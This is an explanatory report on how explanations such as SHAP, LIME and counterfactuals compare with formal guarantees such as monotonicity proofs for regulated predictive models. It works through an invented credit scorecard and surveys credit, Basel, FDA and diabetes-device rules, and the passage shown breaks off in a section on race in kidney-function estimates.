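# Explanations and formal guarantees for regulated predictive models in credit, medicine and insurance

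## What explanations and formal guarantees are

Explanations and formal guarantees are two kinds of evidence about how a predictive model behaves. Such a model takes facts about a person and returns a number, such as the chance that a borrower will stop paying, the risk that a patient will die within the year, or the claims an insurer should expect from a driver. The law partly controls how lenders, hospitals and insurers act on these numbers. Some rules limit how a particular fact may affect the number, as US credit law does with an applicant's age. Others require a firm to give reasons for a decision, and many require only evidence that the model is sound.

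An explanation is an account of why a model gave a certain output. A formal guarantee is a precise statement about the model's behaviour over a range of inputs, supported by a mathematical argument. Explanations are easy to produce and read, so a firm may well offer one where a rule requires a guarantee.

### A model and its inputs

*Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly by the Federal Reserve and two other US banking agencies, defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies "statistical, economic, or financial theories to process input data into quantitative estimates". For someone checking a trained model, the useful fact is that it is a function, meaning that the same inputs always give the same output. The input domain is the set of inputs over which the model has to behave properly, and it usually includes combinations that no past customer has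 presented.

From here on, the example is a small invented credit model. Its two inputs are the number of payments an applicant has missed and credit use, which is the share of the credit limit that the applicant has drawn. The model outputs a total of risk points, and the lender refuses credit at 42 points or more. The model is a tree ensemble, which adds up the outputs of several decision trees. Each tree checks the applicant against a few yes-or-no conditions and outputs a number.

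Tree A gives 10 points for no missed payments, 20 for one, and 30 for two or more. Tree B gives 0 points for credit use up to 50% of the limit and 10 points from there to 90%. Above 90% it gives 25 points to an applicant with at most one missed payment, but only 10 points to an applicant with two or more. The totals are:

| Credit use | No missed payments | One missed payment | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
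| Up to 50% | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Over 50%, up to 90% | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Over 90% | 35 | 45 | 40 |

In the bottom row, where credit use is above 90%, the lender refuses an applicant with one missed payment (45 points) but approves an applicant with two (40 points), so a refused applicant could get the loan by missing another payment. The fault is in tree B, which subtracts 15 points for the second missed payment, while tree A correctly adds 10.

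Few applicants are near the fault. Suppose that 60% of applicants are in the lowest band of credit use, 35% in the middle band and 5% in the highest. Suppose also that 70% have no missed payments, 20% have one and 10% have two or more, and that the two inputs are independent. Then 1% of applicants fall in the cell with 45 points and 0.5% in the cell beside it.

Anyone can spot the problem with nine cells on a page, but real ensembles are too large to check by reading. Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, studied models that predict where the ground will slide sideways in an earthquake. The technique is the same for lending. One of the ensembles had 100 trees with 2,380 end points between them.

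### Monotonicity

A model is monotone in an input if its output never moves in the wrong direction when that input rises and all others stay fixed. Write *f*(*m*, *u*) for the points given to an applicant with *m* missed payments and credit use *u*. Monotonicity in missed payments then means that

*f*(*m*, *u*) ≤ *f*(*m*′, *u*) for every *u* and every pair *m* ≤ *m*′.

The example model is monotone in credit use, because the values never decrease down any column of the table, but one step in one row keeps it from being monotone in missed payments.

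Credit modellers largely agree on the directions. *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?* (Chen and Ye, 2023) gives the missed-payments case as its first example, and *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) adds that heavier debt and lower income should raise the predicted risk of default. According to *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026), the teams that validate scorecards would reject one in which higher credit use lowered estimated risk, however well it fitted the data. Whether any law requires this is a separate question. A behavioural requirement is a rule about how the output may respond to the inputs, and a property is such a requirement written as an exact statement, like the inequality above.

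The words "all others stay fixed" mean that a test of monotonicity must compare an applicant with the same applicant after one fact is changed. Comparing two different applicants can mislead. Suppose an applicant with one missed payment and 95% credit use gets 45 points, and another with two missed payments and 30% credit use gets 30. The second applicant gets fewer points despite having more missed payments, but the difference in credit use accounts for this, and the model can still be monotone. Alif and Afrin (2026) prove in *Monotonicity Under Federated Aggregation* that a perfectly monotone function can fail this kind of random-pair comparison almost half the time.

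That second applicant may not exist in any dataset. As Alif and Afrin put it, "Monotonicity is a property of the function, not of the data", so one can check it at any point in the input domain. They checked neural networks trained on six prediction tasks by several data holders who never pooled their records. Networks trained without constraints broke standard rules on 7% to 87% of the domain. These percentages are shares of possible inputs rather than customers, and much of the domain lies far from any real record, though a lender can still receive an application from those regions.

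### Explanations

Explanations fall into two kinds according to their source. An intrinsic explanation is one that a person can read directly from a model simple enough to inspect, such as the nine-cell table. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper for financial regulators, describes decision trees and additive models as inherently interpretable. An additive model sums separate curves, one per input, sometimes with extra terms for pairs of inputs.

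A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method that somebody applies after training, usually because the model is too complicated to read. Three methods recur in the literature:

- SHAP divides the gap between one prediction and the average prediction among the inputs. The average in the example population is 18.675 points, so for an applicant with 45 points SHAP would share out the remaining 26.325 between missed payments and credit use.
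- LIME fits a simple model to the outputs for slightly altered copies of one case, and reports which inputs matter most there.
- A counterfactual explanation names a small change to the inputs that would have changed the outcome.

A counterfactual for the refused applicant might be that reducing credit use to 90% of the limit would lower their total to 30. Missing one more payment is an equally valid counterfactual for this model. A lender who saw the second counterfactual would have found the fault, but the method isn't guaranteed to return it.

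*An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) warns that post-hoc explanations only approximate the original model's logic and may misrepresent it. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) adds that such an explanation may hold only around one decision, and that in general the only way to find where it fails is to probe the model further.

Intrinsic explanations avoid this problem because they don't rely on a second method that could go wrong, but they don't make the model right. Chen and Ye trained an additive model on the records of 299 heart-failure patients and plotted its curves. According to the curves, high blood pressure and diabetes helped patients survive. The model was easy to read, but a reader needed some medical knowledge to see that this result was absurd.

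### One case and every case

Explanations are difficult to use as evidence of compliance, mainly because they usually describe one decision or an average over many, while a behavioural requirement usually covers every possible applicant or patient.

The lender in the example could tell the applicant with 45 points that high credit use and a missed payment raised the total above the limit. That explanation is accurate and sounds reasonable. The applicant with 40 points gets a loan and probably asks for no explanation. The fault is in how the lender treats one applicant relative to the other, so an explanation of either decision alone can leave it out.

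Averages also hide the drop in the bottom row. Across the example population, applicants with no missed payments average 14.75 points, those with one average 24.75, and those with two or more average 34. These averages rise as they should because the 95% of applicants who use less of their credit outweigh those in the bottom row.

Kumar found the same thing in a trained model. One rule for the earthquake models was that they should not classify ground as likely to slide if its water table was deeper than 5 metres. At a site with water at 5.65 metres, the model still gave a 91% chance of sliding. SHAP attributed this mainly to the site's distance from an open edge, then to strong shaking and to slope. Groundwater depth, the only input the rule concerns, came last. An engineer would probably find this explanation plausible. SHAP had broken the prediction into parts, as it is designed to do,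 but those parts don't show whether the prediction was permissible.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) show mathematically, in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, that if a model can be a decision tree of any depth, no finite number of SHAP explanations narrows down how it could behave on a random sample of other cases. They start with all the functions the model might be, given what the recipient knows about it, and keep those that match its prediction for one case. They then test whether the explanation narrows down how the remaining functions could behave on the sample. SHAP fails this test for such trees because a deep enough tree can isolate each sampled case in a tiny region of its own, give it any output, and still produce the same explanation for the original case.

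The test is strict because it counts only what a recipient can rule out with certainty. Günther and colleagues do not settle what many explanations together might make probable. They also prove that SHAP carries information about other cases if the recipient knows that the tree has limited depth. What a recipient can learn from SHAP about other cases therefore depends largely on knowing that the model is simple.

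Intrinsic explanations can go further and cover every case. A curve in a purely additive model describes the effect of one input for everyone, and the nine-cell table covers every possible applicant. Someone who reads the whole table has fully checked the requirement. An explanation amounts to a proof only in this situation, which requires a model small enough to read in full.

### Testing, constrained learning and formal verification

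Testing means running the model on a finite sample of inputs and checking the results. To test the example model for monotonicity, a validator could draw applicants at random, add one missed payment to each, and see whether the points ever fall. Only applicants with credit use above 90% and exactly one missed payment would expose the fault, and they make up 1% of the population, so a test on 100 applicants would miss it about 37% of the time. A single failure proves the property false, but a test without failures does not prove it true, because the property could still fail on inputs the validator did not try.

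A test that finds no violations can still support a weaker claim, called a statistical guarantee. This is a bound on how often a property fails, and it holds with stated confidence under stated assumptions about the data. Alif and Afrin calculate that if 2,000 inputs drawn evenly from the domain show no violation, then with 95% confidence the property fails on at most about 0.15% of the domain. The bound does not locate the failures or limit how bad the worst one is.

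Constrained learning tries to prevent the fault during training by restricting or penalising models that break a stated property. The common boosting libraries, which build tree ensembles one tree at a time, restrict which splits a tree may make and which values it may end on, as Koklev describes. In the example, raising tree B's final 10 points to 15 or more would be enough to prevent the fault. A penalty only discourages violations during training. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) explains that penalties do not guarantee monotonicity, but suitable limits on a network's weights and activations can. In their experiments, Alif and Afrin made violations rare with penalties, but could certify only the networks whose structure ruled violations out.

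Formal verification checks whether an existing model has a given property across its whole input domain. It produces either a proof that the property holds or a counterexample, which is an input or pair of inputs that violates it. Kumar wrote each tree ensemble as a logical formula, added the negation of the desired property, and used a solver (a program that searches for values satisfying a formula) to look for a counterexample. This is possible because trees divide the domain into finitely many regions and give a constant output in each.

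The example model is small enough to verify by hand. Each of the three rows has two steps, from no missed payments to one and from one to two or more, so there are six comparisons. Five hold, but the sixth, which compares 45 with 40, fails. The counterexample is an applicant with 95% credit use and one missed payment, compared with the same applicant with two. Larger models take far more work to verify. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, shows that checking whether a common type of neural network is monotone belongs to a class of problems that no known method solves quickly in every case.

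Verification remains useful after constrained training because a constraint may not cover everything the rules require. One of Kumar's constrained ensembles provably never lowered the predicted risk as shaking grew stronger, but it still broke the groundwater rule and two others. Those three rules concerned the level of the output, while monotone constraints fix only the direction in which it moves.

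A proof is just as narrow, because it covers only the property someone wrote down, on the domain someone chose, for that version of the model. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) cautions that guaranteeing monotonicity does not guarantee fairness, and leaves open both calibration (whether predicted risks match what later happens) and error rates in different groups of people. A lender could repair the bottom row of the table, prove the new model monotone, and still have put the cut-off in the wrong place.

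## Finding what credit rules require of a model

The example model gives an applicant with 95% credit use fewer risk points for two missed payments than for one. Lenders have good reason to dislike this, but that doesn't mean it breaks a law. Technical papers on monotone models often assume that it does. Wurm, for instance, writes that "Monotonicity constraints are imposed by regulation in credit scoring". Wurm explains that this means a risk score must not fall when a risk factor rises, but cites no legal text.

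Whether the law requires monotonicity affects what a lender has to prove. If it does, one counterexample anywhere in the input domain shows a violation, however few applicants it affects. Otherwise, the lender can weigh that flaw against others.

A legal rule may restrict how a model's output responds to an input, for example by requiring monotonicity, or it may specify only the order of the outputs. It may also ban an input. Many rules require only sound practice and leave the model's behaviour to the firm.

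### Age in US credit scoring

US credit law contains one rule that specifies how a score may respond to a particular input, the applicant's age. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate against applicants on certain grounds, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements it through Regulation B. Section 1002.6, the CFPB's *Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, sets out how a lender may use information about an applicant.

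A lender generally may not take age into account. The main exception is for a credit scoring system, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) describes as one that evaluates creditworthiness mechanically. A system that is "demonstrably and statistically sound" may use age to predict risk, provided that it does not assign a "negative factor or value" to the age of an elderly applicant (62 or older). Under the official interpretation, a scorecard that gives points for age must give elderly applicants at least as many points as the younger age class that gets the most.

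Points count in the applicant's favour here, unlike the risk points in the example model. Three invented scorecards show how the comparison works:

| Age | Rising card | Uneven card | Late-drop card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 29 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 30 to 44 | 20 | 35 | 20 |
| 45 to 61 | 30 | 15 | 30 |
| 62 or older | 40 | 35 | 25 |

The late-drop card fails because it gives elderly applicants 25 points, which is more than the average of the three younger classes but less than the 30 points of the most favoured one. The rising card and the uneven card both pass. The uneven card's points fall by 20 between the second class and the third, but the rule allows a lender to treat people in their fifties worse than people in their thirties.

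The age rule is therefore different from monotonicity. A lender could satisfy the comparison by training a model whose score never falls as age rises, but that constraint would exclude the uneven card, which the comparison allows.

A lender who wants to use age must also keep the scoring system statistically sound. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule that amended parts of the regulation, requires lenders to review the system's performance periodically but sets no timetable for revalidation. Lenders might calculate the delinquency rate in each band of scores, or check whether recent applicants still resemble the population used to validate the system. If the system no longer predicts risk soundly, the lender must adjust it, even if a mathematical proof shows that elderly applicants get enough points.

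The regulation calls any system that does not qualify as statistically sound "judgmental", meaning that it relies on individual assessment. A lender using such a system may consider age only in relation to another relevant fact. A loan officer could ask how long an applicant has until retirement, to see whether their income will last for the term of the loan, but could not refuse someone for being 60. If a lender combines a score with an officer's judgement, age may count directly in the score but not in the officer's assessment.

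Some lenders use different scorecards for applicants of different ages, and the treatment of these systems is harder to turn into a test. Suppose a lender has one card for applicants under 30 and another for everyone else, and a 25-year-old gets 200 points where a 65-year-old with the same record gets 180. Age alone has lowered the older applicant's score, but under the official interpretation the system does not score age, because the second card covers a wide range of ages that includes the elderly.

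If the lender adds a third card for applicants aged 62 or older, the system then scores age, and the lender must ensure that it does not count age against elderly applicants "as a class". A program that searched for pairs of applicants differing only in age would report a counterexample in the two-card system, even though the interpretation permits that system. Before checking the three-card system, someone would have to decide whether "as a class" calls for comparing individuals or groups.

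### Inputs that US lenders may not use

Regulation B bans most other protected characteristics as inputs. A lender may not consider race, colour, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction, and must evaluate married and unmarried applicants by the same standards. The CFPB's commentary on scoring systems states, "Besides age, no other prohibited basis may be used as a variable." A scoring system therefore also may not use the fact that an applicant's income comes from public assistance, which a lender may consider only in a judgmental system and only for limited purposes.

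A ban on using a fact is also a behavioural requirement, because the output must not change when only that fact changes. Lenders can meet it by leaving the fact out of the model's inputs, and a reviewer can confirm this from the list of inputs without any explanation or proof.

Some of the bans are narrower and take more care to follow. A lender may consider whether the applicant's home has a telephone, but not whether the telephone is listed in the applicant's name. It may not use statistics about how likely a category of people is to have children. It may consider the amount of an applicant's income and how likely that income is to continue, but may not discount income because it comes from part-time work or a pension.

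The official interpretation of the income rule says lenders must judge the reliability of income such as pensions from the applicant's own circumstances, "not on the basis of aggregate statistics", but a trained model has little else to base its predictions on. If a lender included the share of income that comes from pensions, a tree ensemble might learn to give pensioners worse scores because pensioners in the data defaulted more often. This looks very much like the discount that the rule forbids. The interpretation offers a simple alternative: lenders can use the applicant's total stated income and ignore where it comes from.

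Regulation B has far fewer rules about the inputs that usually dominate a credit score. Section 1002.6 requires a lender that considers credit history to include accounts an applicant shares with a spouse, but it doesn't specify whether missed payments, debt or credit use must raise or lower the score. A lender "need not consider income at all".

### The effects test and the 2026 amendments

Leaving out a banned input doesn't remove its influence, because other inputs may be correlated with it. Until July 2026, Regulation B addressed this through the effects test (disparate impact), which let applicants challenge a neutral practice that disproportionately disadvantaged a protected group and had no legitimate justification. Under the commentary on scoring systems, neutral inputs could be challenged this way.

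The act does not mention the test. The Federal Reserve, which wrote the regulation at the time, relied on congressional reports when it adopted the test in 1977. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the act supports the test.

The CFPB replaced the reference to the effects test with a sentence stating that the act does not provide for one. The change took effect on 21 July 2026. The law firm Orrick reports in *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) that the agency received about 64,500 comments on the proposal and that most commenters opposed it. Another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, cautions in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) that courts may not accept the agency's reading. The amendment does not change the separate Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme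 Court allowed disparate-impact claims in 2015.

In section 1002.6, the CFPB changed only the general paragraph on the use of information, so the age rule and the bans on certain inputs remain in force. Neutral criteria can still be unlawful if they "function as proxies for protected characteristics designed or applied with the intention" of favouring or harming people because of those characteristics.

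This changes the evidence that a lender needs. The effects test concerned outcomes, so a lender could begin by comparing approval rates between groups. The remaining rule on proxies depends on intention. Suppose a model uses an applicant's postcode. SHAP could show how much the postcode contributed to a score, and a proof could show that the output never depends on race as a separate input, but neither would show why the lender included the postcode. A reviewer would more likely find the reason in the development records.

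### The order of grades under the Basel standards

Regulation B protects applicants, while other rules protect the banking system by fixing how much capital a bank must hold against its loans. Under the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, a bank that meets certain conditions may use its own models to calculate part of this requirement. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision lists these conditions in CRE36, the *IRB approach* chapter of its international standards, which take effect through national law.

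One of these conditions resembles monotonicity, but only across grades. A bank must assign its corporate, government and bank borrowers to grades, with at least seven for those not in default, and measured risk "must increase as credit quality declines from one grade to the ...". Each grade pools borrowers with different characteristics, so the condition does not control how a rating responds when one input changes.

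The example model can satisfy the condition despite its fault. If a bank treated each total in the table as a grade, the 40-point grade would contain applicants with two or more missed payments and credit use either between 50% and 90% (3.5% of the population) or above 90% (0.5%). The 45-point grade would contain applicants with one missed payment and credit use above 90% (1%). Suppose the true default rates of these three groups are 12%, 30% and 20%, respectively.

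The 40-point grade then has an average default rate of

(3.5 × 12% + 0.5 × 30%) ÷ 4 = 14.25%,

and the 45-point grade has a rate of 20%. Risk rises from one grade to the next, as the standard demands, even though the model has put the riskiest applicants of all in the safer grade. They are too few to disturb its average.

Conversely, a model can be monotone in every input and still produce grades whose default rates are in the wrong order. This may happen if it gives far too much weight to credit use and so ranks careful borrowers with high balances as riskier than borrowers who regularly miss payments.

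The ordering condition does not apply to ordinary consumer loans. The Basel Committee has banks sort these loans into pools of similar risk, and several pools may share the same estimates. The pooling must provide a "meaningful differentiation of risk". The standard gives age as an example of the borrower characteristics that banks should consider, so a US bank that used one model for both lending and capital would have to reconcile this with Regulation B.

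### Plausible criteria and economic meaning

A more general condition in CRE36 comes closer to what Wurm describes. The definitions and criteria a bank uses to assign ratings "must be both plausible and intuitive". A model's inputs must be a reasonable set of predictors, and the bank must regularly review the relationships within the model. The bank is responsible for satisfying its supervisor, even if it bought the model from a vendor.

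A supervisor could well object that a rating which improves after another missed payment is neither plausible nor intuitive. But that would be a judgement about the model as a whole, and the bank could answer it with evidence. The standard requires accuracy "on average across the range of borrowers", and a bank that falls short of a condition may try to show that the effect on its risk is immaterial, so a fault that affects 0.5% of applicants might pass. Section 1002.6 contains no such allowance for the age rule, so a lender that gives elderly applicants too few points cannot defend itself by showing that it has few elderly applicants.

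These conditions affect lending decisions as well as capital, because the Basel Committee expects a bank's ratings to play an essential role in approving credit and does not accept ratings designed only to calculate capital. The bank may use somewhat different estimates for different purposes, but must document the differences and show that they are reasonable.

In the European Union, the Capital Requirements Regulation (CRR) puts the Basel standards into law. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which helps to apply banking rules consistently across the EU, examined how machine learning fits with the CRR in *Machine Learning for IRB Models* (2023), which cites two relevant provisions. Article 171(1) corresponds to the Basel condition on rating criteria. It requires banks to use consistent and appropriate criteria for assigning ratings, and to document those criteria well enough for human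 judgement to complement the process. According to the EBA, Article 174(e) requires that risk drivers, meaning a model's inputs, contribute to the assessment "in line with their economic meaning".

This last phrase supports monotonicity better than any other European wording. Missed payments are a sign of difficulty in repaying, so one more should not make a borrower look safer. But the phrase does not settle whether an input must contribute in line with its economic meaning for every possible borrower or only in general. In the example model, average points rise with each missed payment. A bank could cite those averages as evidence that the input meets the requirement, and a supervisor could point to the one pair of applicants for whom it does not.

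The EBA's earlier *Discussion Paper on Machine Learning for IRB Models* (2021) suggests banks took the general requirement seriously. Industry surveys from 2018 and 2019 showed them moving machine learning away from regulatory uses such as capital calculation and towards areas such as credit monitoring. The EBA thought they were probably avoiding a conflict between complex models and the expectation that regulatory models be "intuitive, plausible and based on economic theory". Banks also told the surveyors they were unsure whether supervisors would understand and approve such models.

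In the same paper, the EBA took the preliminary view that, to comply with the CRR, a model should be interpretable and the people responsible for it should understand it to a degree that matches their role. In its 2023 follow-up, which drew on only 14 responses, the EBA warned readers to treat the conclusions with caution but kept the recommendations as a basis for developing machine-learning models.

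### What supervisors expect

Supervisors also describe good practice in guidance, which ranks below the binding rules. In the United States, the main text is the model risk guidance SR 26-2, which the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued on 17 April 2026. It replaced SR 11-7, which had been in place since 2011.

The new guidance "does not set forth enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements", and a bank that departs from it will not face supervisory criticism for that reason alone. A footnote says the agencies can still act on violations of law, or on unsafe practices that result from poor model risk management. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They excluded generative AI, which produces content such as text, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, because both are "novel and rapidly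 evolving". The guidance does cover conventional tree ensembles.

The agencies ask that validation check whether a model is conceptually sound and whether its outputs match later outcomes. They suggest that for some models "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical than reviewing the underlying theory. A bank can therefore reasonably offer SHAP results as part of its evidence. In the guidance, the agencies do not ask for a proof of any property, and the validation section does not specify whether a model's output should rise or fall as any given input increases.

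The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, publishes a guide on how it interprets the rules on internal models. In July 2025 it issued a revised version that clarified its expectations for machine learning (ECB, 2025). *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)* (2026), a summary of the current text by the consultancy Management Solutions, lists several expectations about explanation. Banks should justify their choice of inputs and balance complexity against explainability. Their validators should question whether the complexity is worthwhile and use explanation techniques to look for instability and poor performance.

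Under the guide, a bank should also document the limitations of any explanation tool that is itself a model, such as LIME's simple local model, and should reassess all its explanation tools at least once a year. This is sensible because a plausible explanation of one decision can easily miss a fault elsewhere. The consultancy's summary doesn't mention any requirement that an input affect the prediction in a particular direction.

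The ECB (2026) updated the guide again in June 2026, but removed only the material on credit conversion factors, which estimate how much of an unused credit line a borrower will draw. In the same announcement, it stressed that its supervisory publications "do not create new legal obligations". PwC Legal's *ECB-SSM redraws the boundary between prudential rules and supervisory expectations* (2026) says that departing from a guide should not by itself bring a supervisory reaction. The European and American positions on this are now close.

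### Does regulation impose monotonicity?

The fault in the example model fares differently under each of these texts:

| Text | What it controls | Force | Does the fault break it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B, age rule | Points for applicants aged 62 or older | Binding | No, the model does not use age |
| Regulation B, banned inputs | Which facts a lender may use | Binding | No, both inputs are lawful |
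| Basel, order of grades | Measured risk from one grade to the next | Binding through national law, for corporate, government and bank borrowers | No, given the default rates above |
| Basel and CRR, rating criteria | Whether criteria and inputs make sense | Binding through national or EU law, for banks using the IRB approach | Arguably |
| SR 26-2 and the ECB guide | How banks validate and explain models | Not binding | No, though good validation should find it |

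Wurm's claim is too strong as a statement about credit law. None of these texts requires a score to be monotone in missed payments, credit use or any other ordinary risk factor, and the one rule that governs how a score responds to an input allows the score to rise and fall with age before 62. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that banks that calculate capital with their own models must by law use criteria that make sense, and that monotonicity is one way to do so. Section 1002.6 imposes no equivalent duty on a US lender that doesn't use such models.

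### Why lenders impose it anyway

Lenders have practical reasons to constrain their models even without a rule that names monotonicity. The most direct reason for a bank under the IRB approach is that it must prove its model is "plausible and intuitive", a standard too vague to verify. The bank can, however, verify that predicted risk never falls as missed payments rise, and show a supervisor the result. Validation teams have also come to expect this.

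A constraint can also make a model more accurate where data are scarce. Several respondents to the EBA's consultation named overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in its training data, as a main difficulty with machine learning. Some recommended checking models against economic theory to make them work better on new cases.

The example shows why this helps. Suppose the lender trains its model on 10,000 past borrowers with the same mix as the applicants. Among those with credit use above 90%, only about 100 will have one missed payment and about 50 will have two or more. If the true default rates are 20% and 30%, as before, the second group still has about an 8% chance of showing the lower rate in the data. A flexible model could learn that reversal and apply it to every later applicant. A monotone constraint would prevent this, but it would do harm if the lender had assumed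 the wrong direction.

US lenders must also give the applicants they refuse reasons in an adverse action notice. It is awkward to cite missed payments as a reason when one more missed payment would have secured the loan.

The lender mostly chooses the constraints, so it is mostly responsible for choosing them lawfully. A constraint that fits the data may still be illegal. For example, even if older applicants in a lender's records defaulted more often, a constraint that made the score fall steadily with age would break the age rule. The lender must also decide which inputs to constrain, over what range, and whether to allow rare exceptions, because no regulator has settled these questions for missed payments or credit use.

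## Finding what rules in medicine and insurance require

As in credit, most rules in medicine and insurance let firms decide how a model should respond to ordinary risk factors. Several prohibit an input such as race or sex from influencing the output, and a few limit how inaccurate a device may be. Most of the others require evidence that a model works, or enough information for a professional to question it. Only one of the rules below, in California's car insurance law, specifies how an ordinary risk factor must change the output.

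### Software that a clinician can check

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software that helps to diagnose or treat patients can count as one. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some of the software that advises health care professionals. The FDA interprets this exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document whose current version dates from 29 January 2026. To be exempt, software must meet four criteria:

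- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic equipment.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's test results or published guidelines.
- It offers recommendations to a professional without replacing or directing their judgement.
- It lets the professional "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

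The fourth criterion concerns explanation. The FDA (2026) recommends that developers meet it by describing in plain language the inputs, the general method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. The output should also alert the clinician to missing or unexpected values in the patient's record. The agency adds that it helps to show how the software applied its logic to that patient.

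Two of the FDA's examples show which tools qualify. One is a tool for patients with chronic lung disease that uses their age and how far they walk each day to list follow-up options. It qualifies because the clinician sees both inputs, a summary of how the algorithm uses them, a comparison with similar patients and a warning about days with missing data.

The other tool suggests what to do after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, but it fails the fourth criterion because the clinician cannot tell what information the tool takes from the record, whether the validation data were independent of the training data, or which key variables influenced the recommendation.

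Software that fails a criterion is still legal, but it counts as a device, and its maker has to meet the FDA's requirements for devices. Under this rule, an explanation helps a product avoid device regulation, but it doesn't show that the product behaves properly. The exemption relies on the clinician to notice errors. A clinician could easily review the additive model that Chen and Ye trained on data from heart-failure patients, but its curves wrongly implied that diabetes helped people survive.

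The FDA recognises that people tend to trust automated suggestions too much, especially when they are short of time, so it holds that software for urgent decisions cannot meet the fourth criterion. This is one reason a sepsis alarm is a device. The agency does not intend to regulate a tool that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it would regulate the same tool if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours.

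The January revision moved this time limit from the third criterion to the fourth. According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA's overall approach stayed the same, and the agency still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

The guidance is not binding, although the four criteria come from the statute. Developers may choose how to make a recommendation reviewable. For example, a developer might use SHAP to show which variables mattered most for a patient, which would address the last complaint about the mammogram tool. None of the criteria requires predicted cardiovascular risk to rise with blood pressure. The closest requirement is a limit on inputs, under which the FDA would regulate the cardiovascular tool if it also used genetic variants with no established relevance to the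 recommendation.

### Limits on glucose monitors and insulin controllers

The requirements for a medical device depend on its type. For many moderate-risk devices, the FDA sets "special controls", conditions that every device of that type must meet. Some of the most exact of these controls are for diabetes devices.

The FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) covers sensors that estimate a patient's blood glucose throughout the day and can send the readings to an automated insulin system. The manufacturer must run a clinical study that compares the readings with laboratory measurements. In adults, the results must meet eleven numerical conditions of three kinds.

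Seven of them set a minimum share of accurate readings. For example, of all readings below 70 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), more than 85% must be within 15 mg/dL of the laboratory value. The manufacturer has to show this with 95% confidence, so the observed share must exceed 85% by a margin that depends on the size of the study. If 88% of low readings are accurate and the readings are independent, the sensor passes with 500 low readings, where the lower confidence bound is just over 85%, but fails with 100, where the bound is about 81%.

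Two more conditions limit errors in the direction of change. At most 1% of readings may show glucose rising by more than 1 mg/dL per minute when it is really falling by more than 2, and the same limit applies in reverse. These conditions resemble monotonicity, but they compare the sensor with the patient's true glucose over time, while monotonicity compares two outputs of the same model. They also allow some failures, which monotonicity does not.

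The last two conditions allow no exceptions. When the sensor reads above 180 mg/dL, the laboratory value must never be below 70, and when the sensor reads below 70, the laboratory value must never be above 180. The first error could lead a pump to give insulin to someone whose glucose is already dangerously low.

Even these absolute limits apply to study results, so a manufacturer can meet them with a finite sample. If none of the 3,000 independent high readings in a study breaks the limit, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.1% at 95% confidence. Alif and Afrin calculated the same kind of statistical guarantee for monotonicity.

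The controller that decides how much insulin to give has its own special controls. The FDA created this device type in 2019 for a Tandem Diabetes Care product and added it to the federal regulations with *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022). A *510(k) Clearance Letter* (2026) dated 3 February cleared a Medtronic algorithm under the same device type.

Some of these controls restrict how the controller behaves. It must keep operating safely when it receives data outside the specified bounds, and therapy must remain safe when the controller loses contact with the sensor or pump. The controller may normally take glucose readings only from sensors that meet the conditions above. But the regulation sets no maximum dose, and it does not require the dose to stay the same or rise when glucose rises.

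The manufacturer has to fill that gap by identifying the hazards, designing a measure to control each one, and tracing every hazard to a control that it has validated in the final design. For instance, a manufacturer might decide that the controller must never command extra insulin when the glucose reading is below 70 mg/dL. This is a behavioural requirement, and the manufacturer would then have to show that the device meets it.

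The FDA requires clinical data, a study of whether people can use the device safely, and software testing. It also requires "design verification", which in device regulation means checking a design against its specification, and a manufacturer can do this by testing. The regulation does not require formal verification, even though the FDA lists "latent flaws in software" among the risks. A manufacturer could offer a proof as part of its evidence that a control works, but would still need the clinical data.

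A third type of device only recommends changes to insulin treatment and leaves the patient or clinician to make them. Its special controls, which LegalFix's *§ 862.1358* reproduces, do require the manufacturer to explain how the device generates its recommendations and to provide "robust data" showing that users can understand and interpret them. The manufacturer must separately show that the recommendations are clinically valid.

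### Race in kidney-function estimates

Doctors commonly judge kidney function by the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), which they calculate from a blood test and facts such as age and sex. Older formulas also used race, and one widely used version multiplied the result by about 1.16 for Black patients, which made their kidneys appear healthier.

This affected when patients could get a transplant. In the United States, an adult can begin to build up waiting time for a kidney once the estimate falls to 20 millilitres per minute or below. If the formula gave 18 before any adjustment for race, a patient who wasn't Black would qualify, but a Black patient with the same blood test, age and sex would have an estimate of 20.9 and wouldn't qualify until their kidneys got worse.

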